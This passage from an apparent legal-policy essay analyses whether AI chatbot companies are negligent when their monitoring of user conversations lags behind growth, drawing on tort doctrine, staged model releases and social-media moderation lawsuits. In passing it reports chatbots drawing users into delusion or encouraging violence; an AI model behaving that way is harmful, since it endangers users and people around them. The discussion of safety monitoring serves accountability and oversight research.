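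A company may also get worse results than these when monitoring for other dangers. Anthropic's newer system screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Reflection AI's screened for hacking. Neither shows what it would cost to recognize despair or delusion. Google's researchers found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and several of the suits against OpenAI involve conversations that lasted months.

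A court would have to use the costs at the time of the injury. Adam Raine died in April 2025, after Anthropic had published its first figures and before the cheaper system existed. Fathom, an AI governance group, sympathizes with the juror who must decide whether an AI company took reasonable precautions ten years earlier, and doubts that such a verdict would tell companies much about what to do now. But old verdicts can still be useful. Tug owners in 1932 learned from *The T.J. Hooper* that they had to keep up with cheap new equipment of any kind.

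Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. The design of a company's screening would then itself be evidence, including the threshold for raising a flag and what happens afterward.

### When a check lapses

A tug owner buys a radio once and then maintains it, but someone has to keep watch on a barge or read flags every day. Grady calls the radio a durable precaution and the daily tasks nondurable ones. The Hand formula works well for durable precautions, but even careful people who repeat a check thousands of times will sometimes miss one.

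*Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady 1994) uses the example of an airliner's cargo door. The Hand formula can determine how often someone should inspect the door. If a second inspection before takeoff would cost more than it was worth, one is enough. But even a reasonable inspector may forget to check the door once or twice in a career, and preventing that last lapse might cost more than it would save. By the formula's logic, the law should excuse the lapse.

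Grady found that courts rarely excused lapses. In a 1931 case, *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.*, an employee had to brake each roller coaster car before it reached a curve. He missed one car, which left the track, and the court held that the miss was negligent in itself. Grady calls this a "pocket of strict liability" within negligence law, because people are liable for lapses that even a reasonable person would make. In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat agree that a lapse is not necessarily negligent, and argue that liability for reasonable lapses distorts people's incentives to take care.

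In his 2019 article, Grady gives more weight to the jury's power to forgive. A California driver who ran a stop sign and hit another car told the jury that he was "only human", and won. Juries have also forgiven surgeons who left sponges inside patients and pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug. But judges hardly ever prevent a jury from imposing liability for such a lapse, so the defendant has to rely on the jurors' sympathy, and a large technology company may get less of it than a pharmacist would.

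Whether the law requires perfection matters a great deal for a system that makes billions of checks. Suppose a person makes 200 checks each working day, or about 50,000 a year, and misses one in a million. That person will have one lapse every 20 years. A service that makes a billion checks a day with the same error rate will have 1,000 lapses a day. Few of them would lead to an injury, but if the law required perfection, the company would have to pay whenever one did, which is close to strict liability even though the company was as careful as the best human inspector.

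However, most of those errors aren't lapses in Grady's sense, because they don't come from fatigue or forgetfulness. A classifier usually misses a threat because its developers trained it on the wrong examples or set its threshold too high. This is more like a cargo door with an imperfect latch than an inspector who forgot to check it. Grady says that an airline isn't necessarily liable when a reasonably well-built door fails, because the plaintiff has to suggest a better design and the court considers whether it was feasible and worth the cost. Courts would therefore apply the Hand formula to most detection failures.

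A reviewer who reads a serious threat and closes it by mistake is more like the roller coaster employee, and a jury could hold the company liable for that one error. A company can't excuse a backlog as human error, since it chose the size of the review team. Grady distinguishes a surgeon who has a good plan but miscounts the sponges once from a surgeon who has a bad plan and never counts them. The company with 300,000 unread flags has a bad plan, or at least one that it must justify by comparing the cost of more reviewers with the injuries they would prevent.

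Two cases about falls suggest how a court might use the age of an unread flag. In a 1911 case, a railway passenger in Boston slipped on a banana peel that was black and gritty, which suggested that it had lain on the platform for a long time and that the railway was not patrolling properly. In a 1986 case, someone slipped on waxed paper on a museum's steps, but the paper was fresh, which suggested that the museum was patrolling reasonably and hadn't had time to find it. Similarly, if somebody gets hurt, a flag that has waited a month would suggest inadequate monitoring, whereas a developer that monitors reasonably might not have had time to read one that is an hour old.

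A good plan can also protect a company from liability for what the plan misses. In *Yearwood v. Club Miami* (2012), a Georgia nightclub's guards searched every customer for weapons in two steps but missed the weapon that an attacker used on the plaintiff. The court ruled for the club. Grady thinks the court was reluctant to punish a business that invests heavily in safety. An AI company that screened every conversation and promptly reviewed the worst ones could make the same argument about a threat it missed.

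Plaintiffs may want to show that a company missed earlier threats. Courts usually exclude evidence of a defendant's past mistakes if it shows only a general tendency to be careless, because jurors might read too much into a few unlucky errors. They are more willing to admit evidence of a specific dangerous condition, such as earlier falls at the same spot in a parking lot. A review queue that was overdue for months looks more like such a condition than a reviewer's unrelated mistakes do.

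### Can anyone estimate the numbers?

The lawyer Nanda Min Htin objects in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts can't currently apply the Hand formula sensibly to AI. The burden is undefined because nobody can inspect a neural network line by line and make sure it never errs. The probability of harm is largely unforeseeable, and the loss has no clear limit. Even an AI system's developers often can't explain its mistakes the way an engineer can explain why a bolt broke. Courts may then rely on hindsight and assume that because someone was hurt, someone must have been careless.

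This objection is strong when the plaintiff complains that the developer should have built a model that never gives a certain answer, but weaker when the complaint is about monitoring. The burden of monitoring is mostly spending on staff and computing, which is among the easier things to prove in court. A company can know what it pays reviewers, how many flags it receives and how many of those are serious without understanding its neural network. It can estimate what its software misses by sampling.

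It is much harder to know how many harmful conversations would end in an injury, and how many injuries a reviewer would prevent. Htin points out that people pay less attention when watching a system that is usually right, so a second 100 reviewers may prevent fewer injuries than expected. Still, a wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the company thinks these reviewers are equally likely to prevent one injury a year or 11. The average is six, and preventing six injuries is worth $12 million, so the company should spend the $10 million even though there is a 50% chance that most of it will be wasted.

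Courts have decided negligence cases with less information. The Second Circuit had no statistics on how often barges broke loose, so Hand compared the risk and burden in words. Judges also make allowances for unfamiliar dangers. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), a new system of fire hydrants failed in an exceptional frost and flooded a house. The English court set aside a verdict against the water company because no one had yet seen how such a system behaved in extreme cold. The first chatbot company to encounter a new kind of harm could rely on similar reasoning, but the defense gets weaker with each reported case of that harm.

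Uncertainty about the numbers normally hurts the plaintiff, who has to prove the breach. A rule called *res ipsa loquitur* lets jurors infer negligence from the accident itself, and courts have applied it even to an airliner that vanished without a trace. It probably wouldn't help someone attacked by a chatbot user, since people often attack each other when no software company has been careless.

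Htin would change the law to make the formula workable. When an AI system causes harm that no one can explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognized risk-management standard. The burden would then be the cost of following the standard. A central database of failures would give courts better estimates of probability, and insurers' premiums would put a price on the risk. But a general standard may give very little guidance on how many people should be reading flags, so a company could document every step of its risk management and still have a month's backlog.

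### When breaking a statute proves breach

A legislature can make these calculations unnecessary by requiring a particular precaution. Under the rule of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is itself a breach of the duty of care. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the precaution was worth its cost, because the legislature has already decided that it was. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy after dark without the lights required by statute was negligent as a matter of law.

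The statute must be meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. A federal statute covered ships' radios when the tugs lost the coal barges in 1928, but Hand found it irrelevant because it dealt with transmitters, which let a crew call for help. The tugs had needed receivers to hear the forecast.

A statute could require chatbot companies to have a person read every flag for suicide risk within 24 hours. If a user died by suicide after a flag had gone unread for two days, the violation would prove breach, and the company could not argue that faster review was too expensive. The family would still have to prove that a reviewer would have prevented the death. If the same backlog delayed a flag about a user who was stalking someone, the victim could not use the statute to prove breach, because its purpose was to prevent suicide. Violating a rule that only required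 the company to publish its review times would not prove that the reviews were too slow.

States differ on how strongly breaking a law counts as evidence of negligence. New York courts often treat a traffic violation as conclusive, but in California a driver who broke the law by running a stop sign still won his case. Even in New York, in a case over an injury to a tenant's infant son, a jury could excuse the landlords for not following a required procedure for dealing with lead, because the rule was not part of the traffic or labor code. A new rule on AI monitoring would not be part of either code, so a company that broke it might still be able to ask a jury to excuse the violation.

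## Can negligence law reach the decision to grow?

A company that doubles both its users and its review team may monitor every conversation with reasonable care and still injure twice as many people. Economists distinguish the care level, which is how carefully someone does an activity, from the activity level, which is how much of it they do. A driver's speed is part of her care level, while the number of miles she drives is her activity level. If negligence law covers only care, a chatbot company could be liable for monitoring its users badly but not for having too many of them.

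### Why a careful company can grow for free

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the standard argument that negligence law does not regulate activity levels. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians, but they pay nothing for those accidents because they weren't negligent. They therefore ignore the accidents when deciding how much to drive, and may go out "on a mere whim". Under strict liability they would pay for every pedestrian they hit, so they would make only the trips worth more to them than the expected payments.

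In Shavell's notation, x is the level of care, y is the level of activity, and l(x) is the expected harm from each unit of activity, which falls as care rises. Total expected harm is y × l(x). If a(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the person doing it, after the cost of care, society does best when x and y maximize

a(x, y) − y × l(x).

Strict liability makes the injurer pay y × l(x), so the injurer's best choice is also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care pays no damages and chooses y to maximize a(x, y) alone. The injurer then has no reason to consider the harm when choosing y, so y ends up too high.

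Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot company monitors as well as the law requires, but every 100 million users still lead to $300 million a year in harm to strangers. The company reaches its most profitable customers first, so it makes less profit from each additional 100 million users.

| Users | Yearly profit from this group | Harm from this group | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
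| First 100 million | $1,000 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| Second 100 million | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Third 100 million | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| Fourth 100 million | $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million |
| Fifth 100 million | $50 million | $300 million | −$250 million |

Under negligence, the company serves all 500 million users, because every group is profitable and it pays for none of the harm. Under strict liability, it stops at 300 million, which lowers its yearly profit before compensation by $250 million but reduces the harm to strangers by $600 million.

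The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers rather than customers. Shavell shows that customers who know the risk take it into account when deciding how much to buy, as diners might with a known risk of food poisoning. Customers who underestimate the risk buy too much, and someone whom a chatbot is gradually drawing into a delusion probably underestimates it.

The table also equates the service's value with the company's profit. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for AI developers partly because much of the benefit of their models goes to other people. If the fourth group of users gained $250 million a year beyond what they paid, serving them would be worthwhile despite the harm, and strict liability would wrongly discourage it. A court therefore can't use Shavell's model to decide whether ChatGPT has too many users, because the model shows only that a careful company has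 no financial reason to consider the question.

Courts are unlikely to switch to strict liability, since they usually reserve it for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Shavell (2018) criticizes the requirement that the activity be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Under this requirement, the case for strict liability weakens as more people use chatbots, even though strict liability would make companies pay for the harm that comes with growth.

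### When growth reduces care

Shavell assumes that doubling an activity doubles the harm, because each unit is as safe as before. That assumption fails if a company adds users without adding reviewers. Suppose the review team can read K flags a month and the company has y users. If K/y measures the care each user receives, care falls as y grows. Total harm is y × l(K/y), where l is the expected harm per user at that level of care. Growth therefore increases both the number of users and the expected harm from each one.

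In another invented example, a service with 100 million users raises one million flags a month, which is exactly as many as its team can read. Ten people still get hurt for every million flags that reviewers read, compared with 30 for every million that nobody reads.

| | Flags a month | Flags read | Injuries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 1 million | 1 million | 10 |
| Users double, team stays the same | 2 million | 1 million | 40 |
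| Users and team both double | 2 million | 2 million | 20 |

If the number of users doubles but the number of reviewers stays the same, each user gets half the care and injuries quadruple. A victim can argue that the company should have hired more reviewers, which is an ordinary complaint about care, without having to argue that it grew too much. The company could have avoided the problem by hiring faster or growing more slowly, and the court doesn't need to decide which it should have done.

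Causation is also manageable. Reading the second million flags would have prevented 20 of the 30 injuries that followed them, so each of the 30 victims can show a two-in-three chance that review would have prevented her injury.

But this argument applies only to the parts of monitoring that have a fixed capacity, such as human review, investigations and replies to users' reports. Automated screening can check every message, however many there are, if the company buys enough computing power. It may also improve with growth, because a larger service gives developers more examples of misuse for training their classifiers.

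The argument fails completely in the last row of the table, where no victim can blame a shortage of reviewers. The company has doubled its review team, and the reviewers are as careful as before, yet it injures 20 people a month instead of 10.

Growth can still raise the standard of care when a precaution costs about the same however many users a company has. Suppose a tool for finding banned users who return costs $3 million a year and prevents one $2 million injury a year for every 100 million users. A company with 100 million users could reasonably do without it. At 200 million users, the tool would prevent $4 million of harm a year, and the company would be negligent under the Hand formula if it didn't use it. A large company may therefore have to protect each user better than a small one does.

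Shavell shows that because negligence can't control activity directly, the best standard would usually demand more care than would otherwise be worth its cost. The extra expense would reduce the activity by making it less attractive. A court following this approach might require a company to hire reviewers who cost more than the harm they prevent, in order to slow its growth. Courts seem unlikely to do this, since judges mostly use cost-benefit reasoning to stop juries from demanding too much care.

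### Activities that nobody should carry out

Shavell argues that courts leave activity levels out of the standard of care because they rarely know enough to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. When the right level is obvious, he expects courts to include it. On his account, "activity" means whatever the standard omits, which can include matters that look like care, such as how much a company spends on safety research.

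*Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (Gilles, 1992) is the main source for the reply that many risky decisions can count as either care or activity. Courts have sometimes said that a defendant should not have carried on an activity at all. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured a woman in the road. The club won because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years. But Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if cricket couldn't be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all."

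Pennsylvania's highest court took a similar position in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a weight-loss drug. The court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. A company breaches the duty if it introduces a drug, or keeps selling one, that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan uses these cases against the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who argued in a July 2026 manuscript that negligence law cannot deal with some of the most serious dangers of advanced AI. Weil reasons that courts look for a missing precaution. If a model causes harm that current science could not predict or prevent, there was no reasonable precaution to take, and the developer escapes liability. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have declined to release the model, and that releasing it despite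 a large remaining risk is most naturally described as carelessness. Jurors would probably agree, since their instructions don't mention activity levels.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that social norms explain why courts ignore some choices about activity. A truck driver who takes a longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier endangers more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. People accept that kind of risk from driving, but they do not accept a company releasing a potentially dangerous AI system on the ground that nobody could have made it safe. Ramakrishnan found no case over a model's dangerous misbehavior in which a developer tried that defense. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

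This is a good answer to Weil about releasing a dangerous model, but it applies less well to growth. *Bolton* and *Lance* concern whether to carry on an activity in a certain place or sell a certain drug, and a court can answer yes or no. A claim that OpenAI should have stopped at 900 million users requires a specific limit, and the decision to serve 100 million more looks rather like the truck driver's extra miles. A court may also avoid the question by finding no duty. According to a comment in the third Restatement, it may do so after considering competing social concerns when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product is negligent.

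Causation would also be difficult to prove. Suppose a jury decided that a company with 1.2 billion users should have had only 1 billion. If nothing distinguishes the excess users from the rest, there is only a one-in-six chance that a particular victim's attacker was among them. Every victim would lose, even though the jury had agreed that the company was too big.

### Knowing that someone will be hurt

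A plaintiff might argue that a company with more than a billion users knows that some of them will come to harm, and that going ahead with this knowledge is wrong in itself. Suppose a chatbot seriously injures one user in 100 million each year. With 100,000 users, there is a 0.1 percent chance that anyone gets hurt in a year. With 1.2 billion, the company should expect 12 injuries a year, and the chance of none is about six in a million. Growth has made an injury almost certain, although each user's risk is unchanged.

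In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguished statistical knowledge, which is knowing that an activity will hurt somebody, from individualized knowledge, which is knowing that an act will hurt a particular person. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that some workers will die. People judge it less harshly than a driver who sees a man in the road and runs him over, and may not blame it at all if it takes proper precautions. Similarly, a comment in the third Restatement suggests that near-certainty of harm should count as intent only when the likely victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in one area.

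An AI company's knowledge that it will almost certainly hurt someone doesn't prove negligence, because by that standard every railway, hospital and car manufacturer would be negligent once it became large enough. That knowledge does make the harm foreseeable, and it lets a plaintiff weigh the cost of a precaution against the total injuries.

Strangers are in a different position because their number doesn't grow with the service. If a chatbot that encourages violence doubles its users, each person who lives near those users faces roughly twice the risk, just as a cricket club's neighbors would if it played twice as many matches. This increase is a better reason to object to growth than the near-certainty that someone will be injured, though each neighbor's risk may still be tiny.

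Monitoring can turn statistical knowledge into individualized knowledge. Before anyone checks, the company knows only that a few users are probably planning violence. After a reviewer reads a flag, it may know who one of them is. An unread flag is somewhere in between, because the company has the information but no employee has seen it. A company should not be able to keep its knowledge statistical by hiring too few people to read the flags, so a court has good reason to ask what a reviewer would have learned from the unread flags.

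### Slower growth as a precaution

Plaintiffs will do better if they avoid asking a court to choose the right size for a company and instead name a specific restriction that it should have adopted. They could propose a later launch, a temporary cap on users, access in stages, or keeping a feature out of languages that no reviewer can read. (How a company might tie a numerical cap to its review capacity is a separate question.)

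Some plaintiffs already challenge the timing of a launch. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health. Even if the parents are right, a delay by itself would only have postponed injuries, so they would have to show that more testing would have revealed the danger and led OpenAI to change the model or withhold it.

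Causation is easier to prove when the precaution the company failed to take is a cap on new accounts. If a careful company would have stopped accepting new users in March until its reviewers caught up, the cap would have kept out an attacker who joined in April. The company could reply that he would have used a competitor's chatbot. If he joined in January, before the cap would have begun, the victim must instead show that it would have given reviewers time to read the flags on his account.

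A court could also ask the narrower question of whether the developer should have withheld a feature in certain languages. Suppose a company's reviewers read 10 languages and it launches a companion chatbot in 50. It could have offered ordinary search and translation in the other 40 and held back the chatbot until it hired people who could review the conversations. Speakers of those languages would lose a useful service, perhaps one with few local alternatives, and that loss is part of the burden. Good automatic translation would weaken the claim, since reviewers could read most flagged conversations without knowing the language.

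AI companies can restrict a release. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and web browser, and criminals could have used the same ability to attack computers. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said that wider release would require progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

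Anthropic then widened access in stages. On June 2 it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations, each of which had to meet entry requirements. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but it automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards would also divert some legitimate work. OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity work.

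A plaintiff could cite these releases as evidence that staged access is practical, much as Hand relied on the tug line that supplied radios. The delay before public release was only about two months, and selected users could work with the model in the meantime. But security teams outside the program had to wait for a tool that could have found flaws in their software. The example would also help much less in a case about an ordinary chatbot whose main problem is its number of users, because Anthropic held the model back for what it could do.

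Anthropic's rules on data come closer to making access depend on monitoring. By default, customers of its Mythos models must let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company is preparing a system that would instead let software check prompts and answers in the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, some vetted security customers who already had zero data retention can keep that arrangement. Anthropic has not said in its announcements that it limited the number of users because it had too few people to review their activity.

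## What happened when platforms outgrew their moderation?

Social media companies faced the same problem about a decade before AI companies did. Facebook signed up millions of people in countries where it had very few staff who could read their posts, and victims of the violence that followed have sued. Twitter had the staff and then dismissed many of them. Courts have said little about whether any of this was negligent, in the United States mainly because of Section 230.

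### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook became available in Myanmar in 2011, and users were soon spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In early 2015, only two of the people reviewing problem posts for Facebook spoke Burmese, according to Reuters. Before that, most reviewers of Burmese content spoke English.

By August 2018, Facebook had 18 million users in Myanmar, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook flounders in the fight against hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). It had an outside team of 60 reviewers, according to AdNews' *Facebook 'losing the battle' to combat hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Reuters and researchers at Berkeley still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. By then, about 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

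Facebook had no employees in Myanmar. Contractors in Kuala Lumpur reviewed posts, and they relied heavily on users to report hate speech because Facebook's software struggled with Burmese script (NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*, 2018). Rohingya plaintiffs later alleged that the reporting tool was only in English. If so, many users had no usable way to report hate speech, and adding reviewers would not have fixed that.

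Facebook admitted it had been too slow. A spokesperson told Frontier Myanmar that the company had 99 reviewers for Burmese by November 2018 (*On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*). Of the hate speech it removed, Facebook said it had found 63 percent before anyone reported it, up from 13 percent in an earlier quarter. That percentage leaves out the hate speech Facebook never removed, so it doesn't show how much the company missed.

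Under the Hand formula, the burden of hiring these reviewers looks tiny. Even at $100,000 each, which is probably far more than a contractor in Malaysia costs, 99 reviewers would cost $9.9 million a year, compared with Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion. Causation would be much harder to prove, because soldiers and civilians carried out the attacks and the Rohingya had suffered persecution long before Facebook existed.

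No American court has weighed any of this. A Rohingya woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed a class action in California against Meta, Facebook's parent company, for negligence and strict product liability, and asked for at least $150 billion. A federal judge dismissed it because she had sued too late. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that Facebook lacked enough competent moderators, but the court held that Section 230 bars such claims because asking a platform to review other people's content "goes to Section 230's core". The plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

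### Where Section 230 came from

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after two New York courts had reached opposite results about online defamation. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned a gossip newsletter that an outside firm wrote and the online service CompuServe carried without checking. A federal judge treated CompuServe like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know what was in the newsletter.

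Prodigy, the defendant in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), advertised itself as a family service, screened its bulletin boards for offensive words and appointed people to enforce its rules. When an anonymous user accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. Prodigy said its users now posted 60,000 messages a day and it could no longer review them by hand. The judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it controlled what appeared on its boards, and so was responsible for everything posted there. Under this ruling, a company that had outgrown its monitoring was more exposed to liability than one that had never monitored.

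Section 230 removed that penalty. It prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from someone else, and it separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress wanted companies to be able to moderate without becoming liable for whatever they missed. But the first protection does not require moderation, so it also covers companies that do very little.

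The next year, a federal appeals court extended the protection to companies that know about a harmful post. In *Zeran v. America Online*, an anonymous user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received a flood of threats and complained to AOL, which he said was slow to remove the posts. The court ruled for AOL. It reasoned that if complaints could make companies liable, they would have too many messages to investigate every complaint and would delete anything that anyone complained about. The court treated this volume as a reason for immunity, although in an ordinary negligence case a huge volume of unread complaints might count against the company.

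### Design claims

Courts in the western states now ask three questions: whether the defendant runs an online service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether the harmful information came from someone else. To answer the second, they look at what the plaintiff says the company should have done, regardless of whether the claim is called negligence or product liability. A claim that Facebook should have hired more moderators means that it should have reviewed and removed more posts, which is a publisher's work.

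Plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 if their complaint does not depend on other people's posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a fatal car crash, arguing that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the filter could encourage speeding regardless of what anyone posted.

The Rohingya plaintiffs made a similar argument. They alleged that Facebook's ranking software boosted hateful posts because those posts drew more reactions, and that the resulting likes and comments rewarded people for writing more. The Ninth Circuit replied that the harm still came from what users had written, and that recommending posts is part of publishing them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court had taken the opposite view of recommendations. TikTok had shown a 10-year-old girl videos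 of a self-choking "challenge", and she died trying it. The court held that these recommendations were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

In opinions they wrote or joined, all three judges in the Rohingya case regretted how far their own court had stretched Section 230. Marsha Berzon and William Fletcher wanted the full court to stop protecting recommendations. Ryan Nelson agreed that the law had gone wrong but thought Facebook's relatively simple 2009 software made this a poor case for correcting it. He also doubted that Facebook was a "product", so he expected the product claims to fail even without Section 230. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objects that the events were terrible but the facts look like a straightforward Section 230 case.

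Plaintiffs may still be able to bring some claims about monitoring by challenging a platform's reporting tools. In 2025, in a case about Twitter's tools for reporting child abuse images, the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that the tools were defective. It held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, even though better tools might lead the company to monitor more. The Rohingya plaintiffs could have made the same argument about Facebook's English-only reporting tool, but they mentioned it once in their opening brief and then dropped it, so the court treated it as forfeited. A future plaintiff who argues it properly could challenge how users' reports reach a company, but perhaps not how many reports the company reads.

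### Meta's youth-harm cases

Other plaintiffs took design claims to juries in 2026. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer-protection law, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features that kept a young user on their apps. The Ninth Circuit also refused to let Meta use Section 230 to stop a suit by state attorneys general before trial. According to the Daily Journal article *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal of Section 230 rulings*, the court held that the statute is a valid defense but does not make the company immune from suit. A company may therefore have to disclose internal records and go to trial even if Section 230 would eventually defeat the claim.

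A major trial against Meta opened in California in August (The Standard, *Major Meta trial begins as lawyers spar over witnesses, damages*). By August 28, Meta had agreed to a US settlement (الكرمي, 2026, *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world*). A settlement leaves open how many reviewers Meta should have had, and neither jury in March had to specify a number.

In the litigation, the states alleged that from early 2019 to mid-2023, Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13, the minimum age, and closed only a fraction of the accounts. Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that an account could break the rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation 16 times and be suspended only on the 17th. Meta disputes this portrayal of its safety work. If Jayakumar is right, accounts with up to 16 of these violations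 stayed open because of the suspension rule, and a larger review team applying the same rule would have left them open too.

### Facebook in Ethiopia

Section 230 doesn't bind foreign courts, so a case in Kenya could decide the question that American judges have avoided. In 2019, Facebook announced a review center in Nairobi, run by the contractor Samasource, now called Sama. The center was planned to have about 100 reviewers by the end of that year, working in languages including Somali, Oromo, Swahili and Hausa (Tesfaye, 2019, *Facebook to Open Its First Content Review Centre in Sub-Saharan Africa*). War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020.

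A year into the war in Ethiopia, Meta called its efforts there "industry-leading" in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021). The company could review posts in four Ethiopian languages, and its software looked for hate speech in two of them, Amharic and Oromo. According to leaked company documents cited by Crisis Group, the software could not adequately detect harmful posts in either language. Meta has since made changes, but their value is unclear.

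Abrham Meareg, the son of an Ethiopian chemistry professor, gives the most detailed account of what happened to a single report. He sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization. Meareg and Tekle (2022), in *Constitutional Petition*, allege the following sequence:

- On October 9 and 10, 2021, a Facebook page with 50,000 followers named Meareg's father, Professor Meareg Amare, as a Tigrayan and falsely linked him to the rebels. The second post named the neighborhood where he lived. Commenters called for his blood.
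- On October 14, his son saw the first post and reported it several times.
- On November 3, gunmen followed the professor home from his university and shot him.
- On November 11, Facebook told the son that the post broke its rules and that it had removed the post. The post was still online more than a year later.

If this account is right, Facebook's monitoring failed at every stage: the software did not flag the posts, nobody answered the report for 28 days, and Facebook did not carry out the removal. A report in an overloaded queue can go unopened for weeks, so it does not follow that a moderator in Nairobi saw this one, though the petitioners say there is "no doubt" of it. Either explanation would hurt Meta, but only an overloaded queue would show that it had too few staff.

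Meareg argues that his father would probably be alive if Facebook had invested adequately in Amharic moderation. The dates partly support this, because the killers came 20 days after the first report. A team that answered within a week would have removed the post almost two weeks before the murder. But the post had already been online for five days when he reported it, and people who had seen it could still have remembered the professor's name and neighborhood after it was removed.

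More staff might also have changed little if the company did not want to remove posts. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), Facebook preferred "soft actions" over removal because it wanted to protect its user engagement metrics, and it told one local partner that its staff were not "arbiters of truth". But Meta would have trouble calling the danger unforeseeable, since it had already apologized for being too slow in Myanmar. Nearly a year before the war, the United Nations expert on free expression had also urged social media companies to set up channels for Ethiopians to report dangerous content quickly.

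The petitioners claim that Meta violated rights in Kenya's constitution, including the right to life, but they also use the language of negligence. They allege that Meta had "a duty of care to adequately staff the content moderators" and that the moderators should cover the languages its users speak. By their count, Meta's moderators covered three of Ethiopia's 85 languages. They want the court to order Meta to prove, within 30 days of judgment, that it has engaged an adequate number of moderators who speak the local languages. They do not say what number would be adequate, so the judges would have to decide. They also ask for a victims' fund of 250 billion Kenyan shillings, worth about $2 billion at the time.

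Meta tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts, that it had no employees in Kenya and that its contract with the Nairobi center had ended in 2023. Judge Lawrence Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya rejected these arguments in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). He reasoned that the petitioners were complaining about what moderators based in Kenya had done or failed to do, and that the court could hear that complaint even if the effects were in another country. He referred the case to the chief justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges, leaving them to decide whether Meta had too few moderators.

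Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) records that Meta asked for permission to appeal. By late August 2026, no court had heard the main claims, and a hearing set for November 12 concerned only whether the petitioners could add new evidence. The ruling allowed Meta to be sued in Kenya because its moderators worked there, so a company that puts no reviewers near its users may be harder for those users to sue.

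### Twitter after the staff cuts

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff, and later renamed it X. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can demand answers from platforms, and in January 2024 it published X's answers. The figures compare the company on the day after the purchase and at the end of May 2023.

| Trust and safety staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
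|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
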